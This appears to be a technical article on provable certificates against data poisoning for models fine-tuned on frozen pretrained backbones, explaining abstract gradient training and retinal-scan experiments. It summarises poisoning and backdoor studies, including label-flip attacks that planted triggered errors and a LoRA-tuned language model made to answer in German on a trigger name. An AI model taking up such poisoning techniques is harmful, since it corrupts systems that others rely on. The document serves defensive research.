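# Certifying fine-tuned models against poisoned data when the pretrained backbone is frozen

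## Frozen backbones, poisoned fine-tuning data and what a certificate states

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model through its training examples. A certificate against poisoning is a mathematical proof that no attacker within a stated limit, such as ten altered examples, can change some stated property of the trained model. Many classifiers start from a model that somebody else has trained on a large, general dataset. Engineers often freeze that model's weights and train only a small addition on their own examples. Certificates for this arrangement treat the engineers' examples as possibly poisoned and take the pretrained model as given.

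### The fixed part and the trained part

The backbone g is the pretrained part of the model, whose weights stay fixed. It turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a feature vector g(x), a list of numbers. The head h is the final layer or layers, which engineers train on those vectors. With head weights w, the whole classifier computes h_w(g(x)). Fine-tuning means using a set D of labelled examples, the fine-tuning data, to choose w. Since g never changes, each input has the same feature vector throughout training.

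*Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), a beginner's exercise for the neural-network library PyTorch, trains a network to tell ants from bees with about 120 training images of each. The backbone is ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The code replaces the last layer with a new two-output layer and trains only that layer's 1,026 weights, out of roughly 11 million in the network. Twenty-five passes over the data took 28 seconds on a graphics processor, and the best validation accuracy was 94.8%. Training every weight took 37 seconds and reached 92.8%, but the gap is only about three validation images, too few to read much into.

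An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights inside the frozen model, rather than on top of it. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices to it. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with almost 17 million in W₀. Training an adapter changes the feature vectors even though the original weights stay fixed, whereas training only a head leaves the feature vectors constant.

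People certify models with frozen backbones partly because it is easier. A proof has to account for every value that each trained weight could take under attack, which is easier for a thousand weights than for eleven million. Training also takes little computing time, which leaves more for the proof. Another reason is the source of the task data, which may be a few hundred images off the web or feedback from unvetted users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with the feedback case. Each bad example also weighs more in a small dataset, and five altered images are 2% of the ants and bees data. Trust in the backbone is only a working assumption. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data for pretraining and for fine-tuning may both be untrustworthy and too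 large to check.

Training only a few weights does not by itself protect a model from poisoned data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) attacked image models by changing only the training labels. The models were pretrained on ImageNet, and every layer except the classification head was frozen. With 1,500 altered labels, the planted error appeared on about 40% of the test images that carried the attacker's trigger pattern, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94%. With 150 altered labels, the error appeared on under 2% of the triggered images. Training only adapters can also leave a model vulnerable. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the language model Gemma-3-4b-it picked up a planted habit of answering in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. This happened with LoRA adapters of every rank tried, from 1 to 64. The optimizer mattered more than the rank, since the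 German answers never appeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced AdamW.

### What the attacker may do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Certificates for frozen backbones cover only data poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of poisoned instruction data for language models, likewise assumes that the attacker can inject data but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples.

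Within that boundary, attackers differ in how far they can alter an example. One may only be able to flip labels, so that a photograph of a bee goes into training marked "ant". Another may control the images but not the labels. NIST considers this "clean-label" case realistic wherever labelling happens elsewhere, as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them. A bounded attack allows both kinds of change within limits:

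The set T⟨n, ε, p, ν, q⟩(D) contains every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most n examples, where each altered example satisfies ‖x − x′‖_p ≤ ε and ‖y − y′‖_q ≤ ν.

Here x and y are the original input and label, and x′ and y′ are the altered ones. The subscripts p and q specify the distance measures. With p = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. With q = 0 and ν = 1, a label may switch to any other class. The attack is pure label flipping when ε = 0 and a clean-label attack when ν = 0.

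In an unbounded attack the attacker swaps whole examples for anything at all:

Tⁿ(D) is the set of all datasets D′ = (D \ S) ∪ S′, where S is the set of examples removed from D, S′ is the set of examples added, and each contains at most n examples.

Budgets from different papers are not always comparable. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) counts replacements, as in the formula above. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) counts the examples that appear in only one of the two datasets, so one replacement adds two to the total. A budget may also apply to each batch (the examples used in one training step) or to the whole dataset. Suppose a proof tolerates five bad examples in each of 100 batches. It covers 500 bad examples if they are spread evenly across the batches, but only five if they might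 all land in one batch.

It is less clear whether certificates cover an attacker who watches training and adapts. Bose and colleagues argue that models continually updated from user feedback are open to such attackers, and they class earlier certificates as covering only attackers who poison the data once, in advance. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, follow the threat model of that earlier work but include adaptive attackers among those they cover. Both positions seem defensible. If the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, training is deterministic, and an attacker who knows everything can work out beforehand whatever watching would have revealed. The dataset such an attacker ends up with is still in T(D), at least if an altered example stays the same each time training uses it.

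The argument fails when there is no fixed D. Bose and colleagues study an endless stream of random data in which each new point has a set chance of coming from the attacker. For that case, they have tractable certificates only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. A single-layer head on frozen features is a linear classifier, so the frozen setting is one of the few where their method could in principle apply.

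Attackers also have different goals. General damage means making the model useless, and is measured by the average loss over some set of inputs. A targeted attack aims to cause particular errors, and is measured by the share of chosen inputs whose prediction falls outside a "safe set" of acceptable answers. This set can include more than the true label. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a driving system for which mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe but the reverse is not. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model err when a trigger pattern appears in the input. The attacker needs some control over inputs at test time as well as over training data, so a proof against backdoors has to cover every permitted trigger combined with every permitted dataset.

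### The certificate as a statement

Let M stand for the training procedure, w₀ for the head's starting weights, and P for the property that matters, for instance "this photograph comes out as a bee". With the backbone written out, the general form that Sosnin and colleagues give in *Abstract Gradient Training* becomes:

For every D′ in T(D): if w′ = M(g, w₀, D′), then P(g, w′) holds.

In the certificate, "for every" applies only to D′. The backbone g is held constant, both when training turns the fine-tuning data into feature vectors and when the finished model makes its prediction. A certificate therefore covers one particular backbone, and a different g needs a new proof. The certificate can also be true when g itself carries a backdoor, since it doesn't require g to be clean.

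The starting weights, the data order and settings such as the learning rate are also constants in the proof, so strictly it covers only one training run with one random seed. Retraining with the examples in a different order produces a model that the old certificate does not cover.

These guarantees hold only if nothing in the backbone changes during fine-tuning, and everyday code may not ensure that. ResNet-18 contains batch-normalization layers, which rescale values using averages taken over the current batch. Chilamkurthy's script blocks weight updates in the backbone but leaves the network in training mode, so these layers keep updating their running averages from the fine-tuning images. A poisoned image could then shift the feature vectors of every later input, and g would no longer be fixed. Keeping the backbone in evaluation mode during training prevents this.

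Even when g is truly fixed, some attacks are harder to analyse than others. Flipping a label leaves the feature vectors unchanged, but shifting the pixels by ε moves a feature vector by an amount that depends on g, and the proof must also bound that amount.

### Sound and complete methods

The certificate can be restated as a maximization. Let J measure the attacker's success. If the maximum of J over all D′ in T(D) is below a threshold, the property holds. Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible because there are so many possible datasets, so most methods compute a provable upper bound on it.

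Such a method is sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true. It is not complete, meaning that it does not certify everything that is true, because a ceiling set too high misses some cases. Suppose that no choice of five flipped labels could change the prediction for a certain photograph of a bee. A complete method would certify that photograph. A sound but incomplete method may fail to, and its failure is no evidence that an attack exists. If the ceiling is so high that it rules nothing out, the certificate is called vacuous.

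A method that is both sound and complete finds the true maximum and a poisoned dataset that does the most harm. Sosnin and colleagues introduced the first such method for standard gradient-based training in 2026 and demonstrated it on small linear models.

### One prediction, average accuracy, and what counts as success

The simplest certificates concern a single input, and Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A prediction is certified correct if every model the attacker could produce gives the true label. It is certified stable if every such model gives the same answer as the model trained on D, whether or not that answer is right. Correctness is the stronger property, and proving it requires knowing the true label, which is available for test data but hardly ever for a model in use. A deployed ant-and-bee classifier's predictions on new photographs could therefore be certified as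 stable, but not as correct.

A stability certificate is still useful if D is already poisoned, as it may well be, because the bounded and unbounded attacks defined above are symmetric. If the attacker turned the clean data into D within the budget, then the clean data lie within the same budget of D, so a prediction certified as stable around D is the one the clean data would have produced.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are certified correct. It cannot exceed the model's ordinary accuracy, so the frozen ant-and-bee classifier's certified accuracy on its validation images could be at most 94.8%, however good the proof method. For models that predict a number, the counterpart is a proven upper limit on the average error.

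Certified accuracy is usually pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned dataset for each test input. Suppose a model classifies 100 test inputs correctly, and only two attacks can spoil any of these predictions, each affecting a different three. Either attack leaves 97 predictions correct, but only 94 inputs can be certified as correct. A collective certificate, which considers the whole test set under one attack at a time, can recover some of the difference but takes more computation. The gap would remain even if the method for certifying single inputs were complete.

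For language models, stability can be the wrong property to certify. Ghitu and Wicker compare two answers to a question about cleaning a kitchen surface, one recommending bleach and water and the other bleach mixed with ammonia. The answers already differ in their first words, "You" and "To", and stability would rule out even this harmless difference. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a second property, validity, which requires only that no attack within the budget can make the model produce an output from a specified harmful set.

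## How bounds on a trained head are computed and why freezing tightens them

Flipping any five labels among the roughly 240 ant and bee images gives more than six billion possible datasets, far too many to train on one by one. Abstract gradient training (AGT) instead keeps a lower and an upper limit for every trained weight, and runs gradient descent on the limits so that they always enclose every value a poisoned training run could have reached. Sosnin and colleagues introduced the method to handle poisoned data, and published a fuller version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 that also covers deleted training data and privacy.

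The pair of limits for all the weights together, [θ_L, θ_U], is called a parameter interval. It yields a certificate through one inequality:

max of J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D) ≤ max of J(θ) over all θ in [θ_L, θ_U]

J is again the attacker's success, and M(D′) denotes the weights produced by training on D′. The interval may contain weights that no attack can produce, so the right-hand side can be too high but never too low. This makes AGT sound but incomplete.

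### One training step on intervals

Ordinary gradient descent computes a gradient for each example in a batch, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. AGT performs the same operations on intervals. The weight intervals start with zero width because the attacker cannot change the initial weights.

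The forward pass sends an example through the model and produces an interval for each output. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, describe a separate certifier built on the same idea, and they multiply intervals with a formula by Siegfried Rump. Each interval matrix has a centre m and a radius r (half its width), and the product C of A and B has

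m_C = m_A m_B and r_C = (|m_A| + r_A) r_B + r_A |m_B|.

The backward pass computes the gradients. It starts from the intervals for the prediction and the label, then works back through the layers, multiplying by the weight intervals again.

Each example i has two pairs of gradient bounds. The pair δ_L, δ_U applies if the attacker leaves the example unchanged, so only the weights are uncertain. The wider pair δ̃_L, δ̃_U also allows for the worst permitted change to the example.

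### Combining a batch

If AGT simply averaged the wider limits, it would assume that the attacker had altered all b examples in the batch. The budget allows only n. For a bounded attack, AGT therefore starts from the unaltered limits and adds the extra effect of the n worst examples:

Δ_U = (1/b) [ Σᵢ δ_U⁽ⁱ⁾ + SEMax_n { δ̃_U⁽ⁱ⁾ − δ_U⁽ⁱ⁾ } ]

Δ_L = (1/b) [ Σᵢ δ_L⁽ⁱ⁾ + SEMin_n { δ̃_L⁽ⁱ⁾ − δ_L⁽ⁱ⁾ } ]

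SEMax_n adds up the n largest values separately for each weight, and SEMin_n does the same with the n smallest. This is quick to compute, but it overestimates what an attacker can do. A real attacker must choose one set of five photographs, whereas the formula allows a different set for each of the head's 1,026 weights. The five that push one weight furthest are seldom the five that push the next weight furthest.

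In an unbounded attack, a substituted example could have a gradient of any size, and no finite limit would hold. Training itself has to change. Sosnin and colleagues clip every entry of every example's gradient to lie between −κ and κ, so n substituted examples can add at most nκ to the sum. In the worst case they also displace the n examples that were pulling hardest the other way:

Δ_U = (1/b) [ SEMax_{b−n} { δ_U⁽ⁱ⁾ } + nκ ]

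Δ_L = (1/b) [ SEMin_{b−n} { δ_L⁽ⁱ⁾ } − nκ ]

The δ limits in these two formulas refer to clipped gradients, and the certificate applies only to a model trained with the same clipping.

With learning rate α, the update in either case is

θ_L ← θ_L − αΔ_U and θ_U ← θ_U − αΔ_L.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the largest gradient gives the lower limit on each parameter. AGT starts the next batch from the new interval, which includes the effect of all earlier poisoning. After the last batch, AGT passes a test input through the model and certifies a class if the lower limit on that class's score is at least as high as the upper limit on every other score.

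### What the proof holds fixed

*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT) assumes a fixed data order, fixed starting weights and fixed settings. Sosnin and colleagues note that these assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so takes more computation and loosens the bounds. For instance, AGT could drop the fixed order by looking for the worst examples in the whole dataset rather than in the current batch.

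The budget n is the number of examples the attacker can alter in each batch. AGT renews this budget for every batch and even allows the same example to be altered differently on each pass through the data. This is more than a real attacker could do, but it means the algorithm doesn't have to keep track of which examples have already been altered. Across the whole dataset, the guarantee is certain to hold only for up to n altered examples.

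When the attacker doesn't know the order of the data and the poisoned examples fall into batches at random, Sosnin and colleagues suggest bounding the probability that any batch receives more than n poisoned examples. Suppose 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, are split at random into 100 fixed batches of 100. The chance that some batch gets more than five poisoned examples is about 5%, so a proof for n = 5 per batch covers all 100 with roughly 95% probability.

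### One weight and five flipped labels

A model whose head has a single weight w shows how the limits behave. The head predicts wz, and every example has the feature z = 1 and the label y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is wz − y. Training starts at w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 examples. In each batch, the attacker may change five labels from 1 to 0.

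In the first step, an unaltered example has gradient −1 and a flipped one has gradient 0. The average gradient therefore lies between −1 and −0.95, and w moves into the interval [0.095, 0.1], which is still exact.

In the second step, the unaltered gradient lies between 0.095 − 1 = −0.905 and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and five flips can raise the average by 0.05, so the average lies between −0.905 and −0.85. The new limits on w are 0.095 + 0.085 = 0.18 and 0.1 + 0.0905 = 0.1905. An attacker who flips five labels in both steps reaches 0.1805, and one who flips none leaves w at 0.19, so the interval is now slightly too wide at both ends.

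The excess arises because w occurs twice in the update w − 0.1(w − y). To get the lower limit, interval arithmetic uses 0.095 for the first w and 0.1 for the second, although a single weight cannot have both values. The update equals 0.9w + 0.1y, so each step multiplies any earlier difference in w by 0.9, whereas interval arithmetic multiplies it by 1.1. Poisoning adds another 0.005 at each step in both cases, so after T steps the interval is 0.05(1.1ᵀ − 1) wide, while the true spread is 0.05(1 − 0.9ᵀ).

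| Steps | Truly reachable range of w | AGT interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 to 0.100 | 0.095 to 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.1805 to 0.190 | 0.180 to 0.1905 |
| 8 | 0.541 to 0.570 | 0.527 to 0.584 |
| 19 | 0.822 to 0.865 | 0.715 to 0.971 |
| 31 | 0.914 to 0.962 | 0.483 to 1.393 |
| 50 | 0.945 to 0.995 | −1.940 to 3.880 |

Suppose the model answers "bee" whenever its output exceeds 0.5. AGT can certify that answer from step 8, the first step at which it holds under every attack, through step 30. From step 31 on it cannot, even though the worst real attack at step 31 still leaves the output at 0.914. By step 50 the interval is about 5.8 wide, while the true range is about 0.05 wide. An interval that wide is useless, because w starts at 0 and moves only towards averages of labels, so it always stays between 0 and 1.

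For other settings the width is (n/b)((1 + α)ᵀ − 1). The width shrinks in proportion as the batch size b grows, and stopping early also reduces it. A few large steps give tighter bounds than many small ones. With α = 1, this model reaches its final weight in a single step, and the interval is exact. Sosnin and colleagues likewise found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. In this model one could remove the excess width by hand, by collecting the two occurrences of w. Exact solvers do something equivalent for slightly larger models, but they require much more computation.

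If the attacker may substitute five whole examples in the same model and the clipping threshold κ is 1, the interval after the first step is [0.09, 0.1], twice as wide as for flipped labels. Halving κ to 0.5 gives [0.045, 0.05], which is half as wide, but the clean model also learns half as much in that step.

### What freezing removes

Rump's formula shows how freezing the backbone reduces uncertainty. Let A be a layer's weights and B its input. When the layer is being trained, the weights' radius r_A is positive, so even a clean photograph produces an interval as output. Every later layer then multiplies two uncertain quantities. Lorenz and colleagues say that having to multiply two sets in every linear and convolutional layer makes this harder than certifying a finished model. A frozen layer has r_A = 0. If its input is also exact, the output's radius r_C is 0 too, so a clean example reaches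 the head as an ordinary feature vector rather than an interval.

Flipped labels leave it that way, so the only uncertain quantities are the head's weights and the label. For a linear head, each weight occurs once in the forward pass, so the limits on the scores are the exact extremes over the parameter interval. The gradient is also simple:

gradient = (prediction − label) × feature

The feature is a known number with a known sign, so AGT needs only an interval for the difference between prediction and label, which it multiplies by the feature.

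When every layer of a network trains, the gradient has to pass back through all of them. The weights along the way are uncertain, and so is which ReLU units are on. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so if the interval at a unit includes zero, AGT has to allow for both cases. When the backbone is frozen, no gradient needs to enter its layers.

An attack on the inputs is harder to bound, because the feature vector of an altered photograph is then an interval. Each frozen layer turns a radius r_B into |m_A| r_B. Suppose each of two layers sums 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and each pixel can shift by 0.01. The formula gives a shift of 0.1 after the first layer and 1 after the second. A shift of 0.1 is attainable, but a shift of 1 usually isn't, because no single change to the pixels pushes all 100 intermediate values to their worst cases at once.

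Freezing still makes this calculation easier because the feature intervals do not depend on the head and need to be computed only once, before training. Tighter methods also work better on fixed weights. CROWN, an established technique for finished networks, replaces constant limits with straight-line bounds and chooses the upper or lower line by the sign of a coefficient. Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to uncertain weights, but when a coefficient's interval includes zero, its sign is unknown and their version must use a constant limit instead.

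Bounding the effect of substituted examples requires no analysis of the frozen layers, because clipping caps each example's contribution at κ per weight, whatever features the backbone computes from it. The guarantee about the head would therefore hold even if the backbone were a language model far too large for any interval method.

Flipped labels can widen the bounds more than shifted inputs do, even though they leave the features exact. For a small two-class network, Sosnin and colleagues found that five flipped labels per batch produced bounds about as wide as 200 examples with shifted inputs. A flip moves the label from 0 to 1, while a shifted input moves only by ε. When the model predicts a number and both kinds of change have the same size, shifted inputs widen the bounds more, because a changed input affects both the forward and the backward pass, while a changed label affects only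 the backward pass.

### Training a second weight

Training the backbone as well widens the output interval, which the small model can show with a second weight v that represents the backbone, so that the prediction is v × w. Training starts from v = 1 and w = 0.5, with the same five flips per batch. If v stays frozen, the output interval after two steps is [0.585, 0.5955], a width of 0.0105. If both weights train, w ends in about [0.5845, 0.5954] and v in about [1.0435, 1.0494], so the output lies between 0.6099 and 0.6248, a width of about 0.0148.

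Training both weights makes the interval about 40% wider, and most of the increase reflects a real gain in the attacker's influence rather than slack in the method. An attacker can move the output over a range of 0.0130 when both weights train, compared with 0.0095 when v is frozen. The two-weight model also learns faster. Without poisoning, it reaches 0.624 after two steps, while the frozen model reaches 0.595. After a third step, the frozen model reaches 0.6355 and its interval is 0.0166 wide. The two intervals are therefore about as wide as each other when the models are compared at similar training progress rather than after the same number of steps.

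The case for training few weights is clearer when there are many features, because extra weights can loosen the bound without making the model learn faster. Suppose a linear head has d features, each equal to +1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others, and is still trained with squared loss at learning rate α. The true effect of earlier poisoning on each weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per step, however many features there are. The computed interval grows by a factor of 1 + αd per step, because every uncertain weight adds uncertainty to the prediction, which enters every weight's gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten features, the interval doubles at each step while the true spread falls by a tenth.

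This argument also applies to the head. ResNet-18 supplies 512 features, and the bounds on a linear head that uses all of them can still be very loose, even with the rest of the network frozen. Sosnin and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 32 numbers before training a linear classifier.

### The household-electricity experiments

The most systematic measurements come from Sosnin and colleagues, who trained small networks on a dataset of household electricity use with about two million records and 11 inputs per record. Each network predicted a number from each record, and they tracked the certified upper and lower limits on its mean squared error during training. The basic network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or about 650 weights. They trained it for one pass through the data, or about 205 steps, with batches of 10,000 records and a learning rate of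 0.02.

As expected, the bounds loosened when the attacker could alter more examples or change each one more. They were still informative at n = 10,000, where the attacker can slightly alter every record in every batch.

The other runs fixed the attack at 100 altered records per batch, with inputs shifted by at most 0.01 and labels untouched, and varied the model and its training. Bounds were looser for wider networks and for deeper ones. Larger batches tightened the bounds because the same 100 records made up a smaller share of each average. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also loosened the bounds faster. The batch and learning-rate results agree with the formula for the one-weight model. On the same data, CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals than plain interval arithmetic for deeper networks, but plain interval arithmetic sometimes gave narrower ones for shallow,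 wide networks. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter limit for each quantity.

They also attacked the models to see how much of the interval a real attacker could reach. One attack altered 2,000 records per batch by up to 0.02 to push chosen pairs of weights in various directions. The poisoned training runs stayed close to the clean one and well inside the certified boxes. Another attack replaced records with copies of a target record under random labels, to stop the model from learning the target. The results again stayed well within the bounds. Both attacks were simple, and a better one might get closer to the bounds, so the remaining gap is an upper estimate of how loose they are.

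All the electricity runs trained every layer, and neither of the two AGT papers, appendices included, compares frozen and full training of the same network on the same data under the same attack. Any estimate of how much freezing tightens the bounds therefore rests on the derivation above and on indirect evidence, such as the effect of width and depth.

The depth result is weaker evidence for freezing than it looks, because the attack changed the inputs, and a changed input passes through every layer whether or not that layer trains. A deeper network would have had looser bounds even with its lower layers frozen, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of training more layers. Width has a similar problem, because a wider layer has more trained weights but also passes on more uncertainty from its input. A fair test would also compare frozen and fully fine-tuned models at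 equal accuracy, since a frozen model may need more training steps to reach it, and every step widens the interval.

The derivation shows that freezing removes sources of uncertainty and, for flipped labels, removes all of them below the head. It doesn't show by what factor the bounds would tighten on a real network.

### What it costs

Interval arithmetic takes at most about four times the work of ordinary arithmetic, so AGT with plain intervals should take at most about four times as long as normal training. Sosnin and colleagues say it usually takes less than twice as long. This was true for the digits, where one step took 1.6 seconds with the certificate and 1.1 without, and for a self-driving dataset (53 seconds and 42). On the electricity data, a step took 0.25 seconds with the certificate and 0.12 without. On retinal scans, the certificate increased the step time from 0.10 to 0.96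 seconds, nearly ten times as long.

*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) uses AGT to protect privacy and reports two to four times the normal training time. Training a small network on fixed features from the language model GPT-2 took 55 seconds with AGT, compared with 25 seconds normally. A frozen backbone keeps these times low because, unless the attack changes the inputs, the features can be computed once and stored, and only the head needs interval arithmetic.

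Each run of AGT covers one value of the budget n, so measuring how certified accuracy falls as n rises takes a separate run for each value.

### Why several classes are harder

Sosnin and colleagues get noticeably weaker guarantees for classifiers with more than two classes. The usual loss for these is cross-entropy, which first converts the scores ŷ into probabilities with the softmax function. For uncertain scores, the probability p_i of class i lies between

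1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(ŷ_j^U − ŷ_i^L)) and 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(ŷ_j^L − ŷ_i^U)),

where L and U mark the lower and upper limits on each score. The upper limit on p_i assumes the best case for class i and the worst for all the others.

Suppose ten classes all have scores between −1 and 1. Each class's probability then lies between 0.015 and 0.45. Any one class could reach 0.45, but all ten could not do so at once, because their probabilities would add up to 4.5 instead of 1. AGT ignores this constraint when it bounds the gradients, so it combines worst cases that cannot occur together, which widens the weight intervals for the next step. Because the probabilities depend on exponentials of the scores, this error grows quickly as the intervals widen.

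Flipped labels create a similar contradiction. A real flip moves the label from the correct class to one other class, but the interval for a flipped example allows the correct class to lose its label while all nine others gain it at once. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds tighten if the attacker can only flip labels between particular classes, since only those classes then need the wide interval.

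CROWN offers little help, because linear bounds on the softmax can be far looser than the range of 0 to 1 that any probability must lie in. Freezing the backbone doesn't help either, because the softmax comes after the head, so its input is uncertain whenever the head's weights are, even if the features are exact. Most of the larger demonstrations of AGT avoid the problem by using tasks where the output is a yes-or-no answer or a single number. For example, Sosnin and colleagues merged the four classes of retinal scans into normal and abnormal.

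## Retraining one layer of a retinal-scan classifier on possibly poisoned images

The retinal scans come from OCTMNIST, a public collection of 97,477 greyscale cross-sections of the retina's layers, each 28 by 28 pixels. One class is normal and three are diseases. The rarest disease class, Drusen, is named after deposits that build up under the retina. Sosnin and colleagues used this class to simulate a hospital that wants to add a new disease to its working classifier, using scans it can't fully vouch for.

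The whole network was first trained to tell normal from abnormal scans, with no Drusen scans in the training data. The convolutional layers were then frozen, and the dense part was retrained with Drusen scans added as further examples of "abnormal". Each batch had 6,000 images: half were Drusen scans, which an attacker might have altered, and half came from the pretraining classes, which were treated as clean.

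### How much of the network was frozen

The network is the "small" design from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), followed by a dense layer of 100 units. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) lists the filters as 4 by 4, moving two pixels at a time in the first layer and one in the second. With these settings, the two convolutional layers turn a 28-by-28 image into a feature vector of 3,200 numbers and have 8,496 weights in total.

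The dense layer connects each of the 3,200 features to each of its 100 units, so it has 320,100 weights, and retraining it means retraining about 97% of the network. Sosnin and colleagues describe the trained part as "only the final dense layer", which could mean just the 100 or so output weights above those units, but elsewhere they refer to final dense layers in the plural.

On the larger reading, this tests freezing the lower layers but hardly tests training few weights. The head also has its own hidden layer, so its gradient is not as simple as a linear head's, even when the features are exact.

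### The untouched model as a benchmark

Sosnin and colleagues compare each guarantee with the accuracy of the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. That model was not trained on the Drusen scans, so tampering with them cannot lower its accuracy, and the hospital can always keep using it.

Suppose the pretrained model classifies 75% of test scans correctly and the fine-tuned model 85% (both figures, and those below, are invented). If certified accuracy is 80% with 300 poisoned scans per batch, fine-tuning gained at least five points whatever the attacker did. If certified accuracy drops to 70% with 600 poisoned scans, the proof no longer shows that fine-tuning helped. It may well have helped, since the bound is pessimistic, but someone who relies only on guarantees would keep the pretrained model.

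This is a stricter test than comparing with a coin toss. In this example, a certified accuracy of 70% on a yes-or-no question is better than a coin toss but worse than the accuracy available without fine-tuning.

### Mislabelled scans

When the attacker can only flip labels, for instance by marking a Drusen scan as normal, the certified accuracy stays above the benchmark until about 600 labels per batch are wrong. That is a tenth of the batch and a fifth of its Drusen scans.

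Sosnin and colleagues also tried a simple version of this attack, relabelling randomly chosen Drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the certified bounds. At least part of the fall in certified accuracy on the scans therefore reflects real damage that an attacker could do even by picking scans at random.

The 20% figure applies to a batch, and the share of the whole Drusen set is smaller. Wicker and colleagues counted 7,754 Drusen scans in their privacy experiment, which held out the same class of the same dataset. The listed total is 97,477 images in both experiments, so the Drusen count should apply here too. All the altered scans might land in one batch, so a budget of 600 per batch is guaranteed to cover only 600 altered scans overall, or 7.7% of the Drusen set.

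The proof covers more bad scans if they fall into batches at random. Suppose 1,400 scans, or 18% of the set, have the wrong label. A random batch of 3,000 Drusen scans then contains about 542 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 17, so it is very unlikely to exceed the budget of 600. The chance that any of 34 batches exceeds it is below 1%.

If each of the two training epochs is a pass through all 97,477 images, training takes 34 batches and each Drusen scan appears about 13 times. If an epoch is a pass through the Drusen scans alone, training takes five or six batches. The published description fits either reading. The number of steps matters a good deal for AGT because its intervals widen with every step.

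The batch mix is also slightly uncertain. An appendix gives it as 70% old images and 30% new ones, which would mean 1,800 Drusen scans per batch, and 600 would be a third of them. The main text and the description of the random-label attack both give 3,000 Drusen scans, of which 600 is the reported 20%.

### Altered scans and the frozen layers

An attacker who changes only the pixels, not the labels, can defeat the guarantee with fewer scans. With about 500 altered scans per batch, the bound falls below the benchmark once the attacker can change each pixel by more than 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps from black to white. Five hundred scans are 17% of the Drusen scans in a batch and 6.4% of the whole Drusen set.

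Here, 600 flipped labels have roughly the same effect as 500 slightly altered scans. The numbers were much further apart in the small two-class example described earlier, where five flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as 200 shifted inputs. The settings differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the narrower gap is that a pixel change passes through two frozen layers before it reaches the head, and the interval can grow in each.

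Each filter in the first layer takes a weighted sum of 16 pixels, and each filter in the second takes a weighted sum of 256 numbers from the first. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.05. As a rough estimate, a shift of 0.02 in every pixel then creates an uncertainty of up to 0.02 × 16 × 0.05 = 0.016 after the first layer and 0.016 × 256 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2 after the second. All 3,200 features may be uncertain by that much at once, which makes both the prediction and the gradient uncertain.

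Halving the average weight in both layers would cut the final uncertainty to a quarter of its original value, about 0.05. This would tighten the certificate for the same head, data and attacker. The proof is valid for any backbone, but how much it can certify against pixel changes depends on how that backbone was trained.

### Why the backbone had robust pretraining

For this reason Sosnin and colleagues did not pretrain the network in the ordinary way. They used a method that Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, had developed for a different purpose, which was to stop small changes to an image from altering the explanation of a model's answer. Many explanations rely on the input gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

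training loss = ordinary loss + λ Σᵢ δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the width of an interval containing the gradient for pixel i when every pixel may move by up to ε_t and every weight by up to a fraction γ_t of its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The widths come from interval arithmetic, so the network learns weights that give narrow interval bounds.

The penalty does not act directly on the width of the feature intervals. A network that responded strongly to every pixel, but always at the same rate, would have a constant gradient and incur no penalty. In practice, although the training targeted explanations, it also helped with predictions. On handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues could certify that many predictions would stay the same under small pixel changes.

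Ordinary training can produce a model with few certifiable predictions. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* includes an ordinarily trained network that classified about 83% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its verified error under small pixel changes was 100%, so no photograph was guaranteed to be classified correctly after such changes.

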